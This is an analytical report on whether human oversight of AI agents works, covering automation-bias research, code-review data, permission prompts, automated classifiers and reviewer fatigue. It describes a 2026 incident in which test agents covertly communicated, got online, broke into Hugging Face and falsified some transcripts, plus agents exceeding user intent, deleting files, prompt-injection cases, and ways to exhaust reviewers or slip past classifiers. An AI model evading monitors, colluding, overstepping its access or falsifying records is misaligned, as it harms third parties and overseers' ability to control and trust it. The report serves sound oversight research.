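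The word "solely" lets an agency escape the restriction by having someone rubber-stamp the output. Discretion doesn't solve the problem either, since most of the studies Green reviews find that people are bad at judging when to override an algorithm. Judges who override risk-scoring tools often do so to detain people the tool recommended releasing, and they treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. None of the policies defines "meaningful" oversight.

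Green's larger complaint is that an ineffective safeguard still reassures people. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court had doubts about its accuracy and fairness but allowed judges to use it in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is circular, because a tool is useful only if it changes some decisions, and then the presence of a judge is not enough to justify using it.

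The reassurance also shifts blame from the people who choose a system to the people who use it. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the three companies behind the system blamed the investigators. "It wasn't facial recognition that failed," the chief said, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the people who chose to use such a system in Detroit bear more responsibility than the detective who followed it.

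He proposes that agencies justify a system before they adopt it, in two stages. An agency would first write a report on whether the algorithm belongs in the decision. He would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police. For the rest, the answer depends on how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much individual judgement the decision needs. People should decide alone when the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is unreliable. If little judgement is needed and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, it can play the main role, and too much human involvement might even make the decisions worse.

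If the agency plans to rely on human oversight, it would also have to run experiments showing that the oversight works, first with ordinary people and then with the officials who will use the system, and keep monitoring it after launch. Without good evidence, the agency should assume the oversight is ineffective. In the second stage, the public or an elected body would review the report and approve or reject the system. Green's local model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

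Green wrote about tools that score people or match faces. An agent would be harder to test in this way because its developer may replace the underlying model within months, and its behaviour depends on the tools and permissions each customer gives it. An agency would have to decide how big a change requires new experiments. Testing after every update would be slow, but if the agency tested only once, its results would soon be out of date.

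### A reviewer with everything they need

Green's evidence also counts against the institutional view. He accepts that training and better design might improve oversight but doubts they would fix it. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and the bias persists even when people are explicitly told to verify the machine's output. Explaining a wrong recommendation can make people trust it more. Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own. Like Passi and Singh, Green puts responsibility on institutions, but he has much less faith in the reviewer.

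In the first section's invented example, 27 reviewers examined every action and stopped only half of the harmful ones. Suppose the deployer hires another 27 people so that a second reviewer checks everything the first one approves. If the second catches half of the harmful actions the first missed, together they stop 75%. If both tend to miss the same things, the figure could stay close to 50% despite the doubled payroll.

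Reviewers of agents may do better than Green's evidence suggests. Much of that evidence concerns forecasts, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which even an expert with unlimited time can't verify when the forecast is made. Many of an agent's actions are easier to check. For example, a reviewer can compare a payment with an invoice. Some of Green's own sources also found that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and that people do better when they record a preliminary judgement before seeing the machine's. In the biology lab, finding the fruit-fly error took a team with the right expertise and the time to reread the procedure. But the team was there specifically to evaluate agents, and no one knows how many errors it missed.

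Passi and Singh concede that the gap between an agent's speed and human attention creates "structural barriers" to monitoring it live. A defender of the institutional view can answer that the deployer chose to run the agent at that speed, and could have run fewer agents or none. This is true, but it makes the view impossible to refute, because any failure can then be blamed on the decision to deploy. A more testable claim is that, among organisations running similar agents, those that provide more time, training, authority and safety features stop more of the harm. Neither the fieldwork nor the German interviews makes that comparison.

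### Where the two views part

Both sides accept that reviewers often do a poor job today. They also agree on more remedies than their slogans suggest, since Rojas and Amazon's Brandwine both want tight permissions. They disagree about what happens when a deployer slows its agents down, buys better tools, hires more people or asks more of its suppliers.

| Question | If technical limits come first | If institutional choices come first |
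|---|---|---|
| Can people keep pace with agents, and who sets the pace? | Reviewers fall behind at any speed that makes agents worth having | Deployers set the pace through the number of agents, their permissions and the actions that must wait |
| Do better review tools raise the catch rate? | Yes, and without them extra reviewers achieve little | Only if reviewers have the time, knowledge and authority to act on what they see |
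| Do staff, time and money raise the catch rate? | A little, until fatigue, lost skills and shared blind spots cancel the gains | Substantially, because most reviewers now work without adequate support |
| Does purchasing change the safety features of deployed products? | Not much, where no one yet knows how to build the feature | Yes, because developers supply what large customers insist on |

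## Whether human review can keep pace with agents, and who sets the pace

Software development is the easiest place to measure how far reviewers fall behind, because agents do more work there than in any other field and every proposed change leaves a dated record. A developer who wants to change shared code opens a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews it before anyone merges it. Comparing the number of pull requests with the number of reviews gives a fair idea of what share of changes get reviewed.

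### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a customer-support software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed the engineers a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company gave the researchers its internal records, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

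The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the early 2025 rate of 21.2 a month. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check.

The share of pull requests with a human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Many of the human reviews were only a click on "approve", and the share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. The table converts these percentages into rough numbers, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025.

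| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| At least one human review | 89 | about 211 |
| A human review with a written comment | 39 | about 65 |
| No human review | 11 | about 99 |
| An automated review | 19 | about 260 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no colleague reviewed still grew ninefold. The median reviewer kept writing comments in about three reviews a month and handled the extra load by approving about twice as many pull requests without comment. The changes were no easier to check, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. This looks like a real limit on how much careful reviewing a person does alongside other work, and it is the best evidence here for the technical view.

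It is less clear that the lost reviews did any harm. The share of pull requests that were later reversed fell slightly, and in the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues also call the merge rate flat, though it fell from 91% to 85%. Perhaps the old reviews caught little that mattered, or the automated ones caught it instead. The researchers rule out a sudden drop in quality, but a slower decline is possible because some defects may not have surfaced yet, and counts of reversals miss outages, security holes and code that will be hard to maintain.

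The chief technology officer influenced the pace, but the email alone changed little. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept growing as they used it more. The company made heavy use easy by not capping spending on AI tools. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its monthly bill for one of them, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer. The target counted merged pull requests but did not measure how well they had been checked. Late in the period, the company also began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

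He and his colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside any target for output, deciding in advance which changes can skip human review, and tracking the code that people no longer look at. The company could have done all three in June 2025. These steps would have forced someone to decide whether the extra output was worth the loss of review, though they would not have made reviewers faster.

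The doubling is probably near the upper end of what to expect, because the company was an unusually favourable setting, with many new code repositories and a strong push from senior management. Developers also chose when to start using AI. The researchers' main estimate, which adjusts for trends that affected everyone in the same month, is that AI raised a developer's output by 46%.

### Review in open-source projects

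Average figures from outside that company look better, though the extremes look worse. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI, roughly the same share as in early 2024, before agentic coding tools were in use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI.

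That gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of it. Among "fleet operators", the contributors who show the heaviest signs of automation, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their work was already reviewed less than other people's, and agents seem to have widened the difference. Reviewers can apparently still keep up with a typical contributor, but not with the few who produce far more than their colleagues can read.

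Studies disagree about whether reviewers take longer over AI-written code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from all five agents it examined were merged faster on average than human ones, though those from four of the five drew more comments. The paper suggests that developers may give some agents simpler, better-defined tasks, which would shorten the review.

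A fast merge can also mean that hardly anyone reviewed the change. In the open-source projects covered by *On Autopilot?* (2026), contributors closed most of the pull requests they had made with AI without explicit review. Those with little ownership of the code got these changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, which is strange because projects usually trust newcomers less. The time a pull request stays open is therefore a poor measure of whether review is keeping pace.

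Many reviewers have responded to the volume by using AI themselves. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which only 1% of developers had no experience of AI in code review. Those who used it reported slightly more difficulty with reviewing than those who didn't. Interviews suggest that this is because people turned to AI review when they had too much to read.

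### How long agents run unattended

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median stretch is about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat.

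A person can easily follow an agent that stops every 45 seconds. If it runs for 45 minutes without stopping, the person may have to reconstruct hundreds of steps, and a user with several agents open has to do this for each one. Anthropic has reported that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code, so even a one-in-a-thousand event isn't rare across all users.

Experienced users approve fewer actions manually than new users but interrupt the agent more often. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users interrupt in about 9% of stretches of work, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks people move from approving each step (in the loop) to watching and stepping in (on the loop). The interruptions are evidence that users are paying some attention, but not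 that they are catching harmful actions. About a third of the interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

The longest running times rose smoothly, without jumps when Anthropic released new models. If the models' ability alone had limited running times, each release should have produced a jump. Anthropic infers that users could already have let the agent run for longer than they did, and that growing trust and more ambitious projects explain part of the rise. Since Claude Code asks for approval by default, people who let it run unattended have changed a setting. This supports the view that users choose the pace, though Anthropic sells the product and has an interest in showing that users handle it sensibly.

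Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers built on its models. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the invented fleet in the first section, which performs 600 consequential actions an hour, would perform about five irreversible ones an hour. A single reviewer who spent two minutes on each could approve them all in ten minutes.

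The figure is encouraging, but it is a poor basis for a policy on its own. Claude made the classifications, and Anthropic could not see whether some of the actions were real or simulated. Human involvement also appeared lower on the hardest tasks, at 67% of actions compared with 87% on the simplest. And steps that each look reversible can together cause serious harm.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

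In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July.

The dates in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report suggest that something other than the agents' speed caused the delay.

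| Date in 2026 | What people or monitors noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual activity, which responders traced to a test | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
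| 5 July | An alert led responders to an internal service that agents had taken over | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | The monitoring did not alert the researchers running the test | Agents got back online on 8 July and entered Hugging Face on 11 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
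| 19–20 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

The intrusion came two weeks after the June alert and more than six weeks after the first sighting, which was enough time for people to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) describes significant gaps in monitoring and governance.

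The agents' activity did leave records. For the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the AI evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research drew on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale.

OpenAI already had software that checks a model's chain of thought for signs of trouble. It monitored many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but OpenAI says it did not monitor these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. Under a new rule, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If the estimate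 is right, a person following that rule would have had plenty of time to pause the tests before the break-in.

The estimate deserves less weight because OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight from this incident, and checking the company's report was outside the scope of METR's investigation. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. In June, an alert worked and people investigated, but the test continued.

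Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. By that account the failure was institutional, but having more people read transcripts might not have been enough. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in five days. Reading them at ten seconds each would take about 194 hours. METR's investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

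Reading a random sample of transcripts would have worked better late in the incident than early. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 40,000, a sample of 100 transcripts would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of the 1,200 agents that eventually used the message board. In the first few hours, when about 50 agents had found it, the chance would have been 12%. Early detection required an automated monitor, which OpenAI had but wasn't using here.

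Repairs and shutdown were also slow, and each day without a reliable stop control gave the agents more time. Agents were back online a day after testing resumed on 7 July. After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the model family, then found and stopped another copy on 29 July. OpenAI is now building tools to halt tests across the whole company.

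### Whether a company can slow down

A company might accept all this and still say that it can't wait for human approval. One reason might be security, since OpenAI expects attackers to use groups of agents that find and combine weaknesses faster than human intruders do. Another might be competition. If its rivals don't make their agents wait, they may release products sooner, and a manager may feel that the company has to match their speed.

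Strong competition made it expensive for OpenAI to slow down after the break-in, but it was still able to do so, and few companies face stronger competition. It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its account on 26 August. OpenAI says its response came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research".

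However, the pause came after an attack on another company, and a temporary stop doesn't show that OpenAI would accept a permanently slower pace. During the pause, OpenAI moved staff to safety work and expanded automated monitoring, but it didn't return to human approval of each action. It eventually wants shutdown for severe problems to be fully autonomous. OpenAI seems to have concluded that people can choose when to run agents, but that software has to do much of the monitoring while they run.

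The competitive argument is also weaker for the tests than for a finished product, because no customer or intruder was waiting for the next action. OpenAI chose to give some agents far more computing effort than its public products allow, and the incident came mainly from agents that used a lot of it. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Shorter runs, or a safe way for agents to give up, would have left less activity to monitor.

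### Limits that act before people can

Electronic trading shows what to do when waiting for human review isn't practical. On 1 August 2012, by the usual account, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent huge numbers of unintended orders to US stock markets for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. A person can press a stop button in that time but may not be able to work out which system is at fault, and the losses by then can be ruinous.

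The US market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have automatic controls that block orders above preset financial limits before they reach the market. People choose the limits, and software applies them to each order. The rule was already in force when Knight failed, so requiring limits does not guarantee that they will work. But the rule does show that regulators can demand control over a fast system without asking a person to approve every action.

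The same approach could work for an agent that spends money or changes a network, as long as someone can express the danger as a number or a forbidden action. A spending cap is easy to define, while a limit that catches a plausible but wrong scientific analysis is much harder to write.

### Which tasks are too fast

Whether an action should wait depends on what the delay costs and how much harm the review is likely to prevent. Leaving aside the reviewer's pay, approval is worth having when:

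cost of delay per minute × minutes waited < chance of harm × catch rate × size of harm

Suppose one proposed payment in 100 is wrong, a wrong payment costs $10,000, and a reviewer catches half of the wrong payments. Each review then prevents an average of $50 of harm. Holding an ordinary invoice for an hour costs almost nothing, so the payment should wait. Now suppose an agent proposes to disconnect a computer during an attack that causes $1,000 of damage a minute. If the error rate, the cost of a mistake and the reviewer's catch rate are the same, a ten-minute wait for review costs $10,000 and prevents an average of $50 of harm.

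Few of the tasks discussed so far resemble the attack, though automated trading and the first response to an intruder do. Even when responding to an intruder, an agent could disconnect a machine immediately and wait for permission to erase it. Merging code, paying invoices, checking trucking companies and testing models can usually wait for approval, though approving every small step would often not be worth it. Organisations run these tasks without prior approval because they want more output, lower costs or less interruption.

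A deployer has less freedom to set the pace when its agents deal with other organisations' agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs entirely from shared platforms, where no participant controls the whole, and from the open internet, where there may be no central authority. A company can pause its own purchasing agent, but it can't make a supplier's agent hold an offer open while someone reviews the deal.

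## Whether better review tools make oversight effective

When an action can wait for approval, the delay is worthwhile only if reviewers stop harmful actions. The calculations in the first section assumed that reviewers catch half of them. In experiments published in 2026, people reviewing agents' actions caught from 14% to 76% of the bad ones, depending partly on what the software showed them.

### One dangerous command per session

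Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the lowest figure, from a study of the company's coding agent with 1,053 paid professional testers. A research vendor recruited them to do coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

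The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
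| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers to auto mode would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that auto mode caught but only 5% of those it missed, where their help would have been most useful. Six commands are too few to support a firm conclusion, but they give no sign that a person clicking through prompts is good at catching what the software misses.

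Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, but each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the command at a random point in the session. If it didn't, people who click quickly may be overrepresented among those who had already answered 50 prompts. Fatigue explains only part of the result, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

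Anthropic sells both the agent and the automated reviewer, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. A developer might be more careful with a database that customers depend on, or less careful in a familiar project. The study also tested only one kind of decision, whether to allow a single command, so it doesn't show how well people review plans or finished work. These limits could easily change the figure for human reviewers, but they are less likely to reverse the ranking for commands as plainly dangerous as these.

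### How the automated reviewer decides

A reviewer that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command, so it also matters how often auto mode blocks harmless ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives some figures and explains the design. Claude Code can read files, and edit those inside the project, without review. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a language model with instructions for deciding what to block.

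The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking, and then reasons at more length about anything it flagged. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. The agent therefore can't argue for a bad action, and text on a malicious web page can't reach the classifier directly.

On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and both stages together blocked 0.4%. At 600 harmless actions an hour, that means about 51 false alarms with the first stage alone and two or three with both. However, the second stage also lets more harm through. In 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the first stage alone missed 6.6% and both stages together missed 17%.

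In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic concedes that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes. Yan (2026) notes in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that independent testing has found that automated permission systems miss some unauthorised actions when instructions are ambiguous.

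Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it was at least on the scale of deleting rows from a production database.

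Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show which mode led to serious harm more often overall. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 100 with manual approval and 300 in auto mode. About 6 of the manual sessions and 7 of the auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, making auto mode slightly worse. Anthropic hasn't published the totals needed to make this comparison. Users also chose which mode to work in and may have kept manual approval for riskier jobs. The study with paid testers is better evidence because the person and the software judged the same commands.

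### Fewer and larger questions

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show careless review, because if one command in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. But other evidence suggests that many people don't read the prompts. In screening for a small user study reported in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 3 of 16 people said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they choose "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

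Many users have turned off some or all permission prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

People treat plans differently from shell commands. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan is written in ordinary language and arrives before the work starts, when it is still easy to change course. It also concerns what the user wants done, which the user knows more about than shell commands. This might suggest that agents should ask fewer, larger questions.

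The figures don't prove this, because users may reject a plan for reasons other than harm, such as preferring another design or wanting to add a detail. Nobody planted dangerous steps in these plans, so there is no catch rate to compare with 13.6%. An agent can also depart from a plan after the user approves it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which involving users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately. A fair test would hide the same harmful step in a plan for some reviewers and in a stream of prompts for others.

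A developer can also reduce the number of questions an agent asks by limiting what it can damage. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that letting commands run freely inside a sandbox cut prompts by 84%. This works only if someone has set the sandbox's boundaries correctly.

Coding agents can damage files when users turn off approval prompts and nothing replaces them. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. Missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 of those, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user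 enough information to judge, and a few reports belong to both groups. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

In most of the cases where human review failed, the user was never shown a prompt, so clearer wording would not have helped. The collection can't show how often prompts prevent damage, since people rarely complain publicly about a deletion they refused. Failures of user review also weren't the most common cause. Failures in the harness contributed to 218 reports, and the model's mistakes contributed to 168.

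Zhong and colleagues propose having the user review an agent's changes in one batch at the end, before they become permanent. They built a file system that holds the changes in a staging area, shows the agent what each command changed, and lets it undo mistakes before the user's review. The system still requests approval before sensitive reads, because nobody can undo the leak of a password. Agents detected and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other 3, the agent mistook the harmful changes for part of the job and left them in the batch, where the user could reject them.

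A user might not notice them there, especially in a list of several hundred changes, but the approach does make a late discovery less damaging. Among reports where the outcome was known, 40% involved at least some permanent loss. *Let the Agent Do It?* makes the more modest proposal that permission prompts show whether the user can reverse the action, so that people know which prompts deserve their attention.

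### How many actions to send to a reviewer

If attention runs out, a developer has to decide how much of it to use. *Oversight Has a Capacity* treats this decision as a calculation, using 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. The author labelled each action as safe, in need of approval, or forbidden. The guard that filters the actions gives each one a risk score from 0 to 100.

The calculation starts by putting a price on errors. Letting a forbidden action run costs 50 points, letting through one that needed approval costs 5, and bothering the reviewer with a safe action costs 1. If the reviewer never makes a mistake, the cheapest policy is to escalate almost everything, because the guard is bad at telling the hard cases apart. A second calculation then replaces the perfect reviewer with one who tires:

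reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews so far − capacity))

Capacity is the number of reviews a person can do before attention starts to fade. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is right every time up to the 25th review, 60% of the time at the 45th, and 20% of the time from the 65th onwards. The best escalation rate then comes from trial and error:

1. Choose a risk score as the threshold. Actions below it run automatically, and the reviewer gets the rest.
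2. Count the dangerous actions that ran without review.
3. Go through the escalated actions in order and work out the chance that the reviewer, by then more or less tired, misses each dangerous one.
4. Add the two kinds of miss together, repeat with other thresholds, and keep the threshold with the lowest total.

| Reviews before attention fades | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
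|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the guard escalates all 125 actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the reviewer does roughly the last 60 reviews at the minimum reliability of 20%. At the best escalation rate, the reviewer does only 80 reviews, about 16 of them at that minimum. The guard then lets some dangerous actions through without review, but the reviewer's better attention more than makes up for them.

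The same applies when an attacker deliberately tries to tire the reviewer. In a simulated attack that surrounds one malicious action with 50 harmless ones, a guard that escalates 88% of routine actions lets the malicious one through 40% of the time. A guard that escalates 26% of them stops it every time, but it also starts to fail at about 100 harmless actions.

No actual reviewer took part in the work. As the paper acknowledges, more escalation can make oversight worse in its results because it assumes that reliability falls with every review past capacity. The formula also has no term for rest, so the reviewer never recovers. One person assigned the labels, and the three AI personas standing in for human reviewers agreed only moderately about which actions were risky.

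Anthropic's testers caught less as they reviewed more prompts, as the simulation assumes, but they caught about 17% at the beginning, whereas the simulated reviewer starts out perfect. For people like them, fewer prompts might raise the catch rate from 5% to 17%, but probably not much higher. Raising it further requires changing what they see or how they check it.

### What the reviewer sees

Suppose a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. A malicious note in one of the files leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, and the agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The approval request looks fine because it lists an approved recipient and an ordinary file. To see the problem, the reviewer has to know what the agent put into the report several steps earlier.

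*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four approval screens on requests of this kind. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third added the user's original instruction and a full chronological log. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect, for example, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. Twenty volunteers used each screen, and each volunteer made 12 decisions.

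| Screen | Unsafe requests stopped | Legitimate requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Instruction and full log | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| Instruction and linked consequences | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

This is the clearest evidence here that a tool can raise the catch rate. Most of the gain came from providing the missing facts. Organising them added an estimated 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this further gain is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from an improvement of 19.7 points to a worsening of 3.8. Organising the facts didn't help with violations that depended on several linked steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

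Half of the requests were malicious, so the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious. In real work, harmful requests are much rarer and people expect the next one to be fine. This may be one reason even the most basic screen did so much better here than Anthropic's prompts, although the tasks also differed.

The better screen also takes twice as long to use, so reviewers who are short of time may stop fewer harmful requests with it. In 45 usable minutes, a reviewer could answer about 166 requests with the short description or 81 with the linked consequences. If one request in ten is harmful and each screen's catch rate stays the same, the reviewer stops about 7.5 harmful requests with the short description and 6.2 with the linked consequences. If only 80 requests arrive, the reviewer can answer them all with either screen, and stops about 3.6 harmful requests with the short description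 and 6.1 with the linked consequences. A deployer that buys a more informative tool without reducing the queue may therefore end up with less protection.

In Yan's experiment, people often approved problematic actions that software had flagged for them. The experiment had 113 people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. In one group, a model reviewed the actions first and sent the doubtful ones to the participant. The model escalated all seven, but participants approved 46% of them.

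That result is less bad than it sounds, because participants may have wanted some of the extras. In every group, most people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and nobody was spending real money. Still, 41% of participants in that group let the assistant read recent bank transactions, which the task didn't require. The group that approved every action individually did about the same, approving 40% of the seven extras.

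Tools that summarise how an agent reached its result have done less to improve reviewers' accuracy. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, a participant who had asked for a pizza believed the log when it listed three items in the cart, though the browser showed two. In the second, participants found the fewest errors when they were given a flowchart of the agent's process. Participants who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably.

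For the third study, the researchers built a screen that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. The study had only twelve participants, so it can't rule out a modest improvement in accuracy, but the added confidence is concerning because the tool is meant to make people check the agent's work.

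*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) also reports misplaced confidence. In the study, 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code that visibly failed, or code with a defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling sure of their judgement. Some made only generic checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and others found evidence of it but misinterpreted it.

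This suggests that review tools should instead turn silent errors into visible failures. In the biology lab, an automatic check that counted the flies included in the average would have exposed the agent's mistake immediately, without anyone having to read its code. But someone who knows the subject still has to think of the check in advance.

Human supervision can also help when the manipulation is visible on the screen. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants completed eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing an agent on websites with manipulative designs. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, overseeing an agent helped people avoid the manipulation but narrowed their attention and increased their mental load.

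Hossain and colleagues also tested the software behind their screen without a reviewer, letting it block actions on its own. One agent's unsafe effects fell from 52 in 120 runs to 6, while the legitimate tasks it completed fell from 104 to 100. That is a larger reduction in unsafe effects than people achieved with any of the screens, though the tests weren't the same and the software had a complete record of events, which a real company may not have. This is the second case, after auto mode, where software stopped more than people did.

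### Whether a model's approval counts as human oversight

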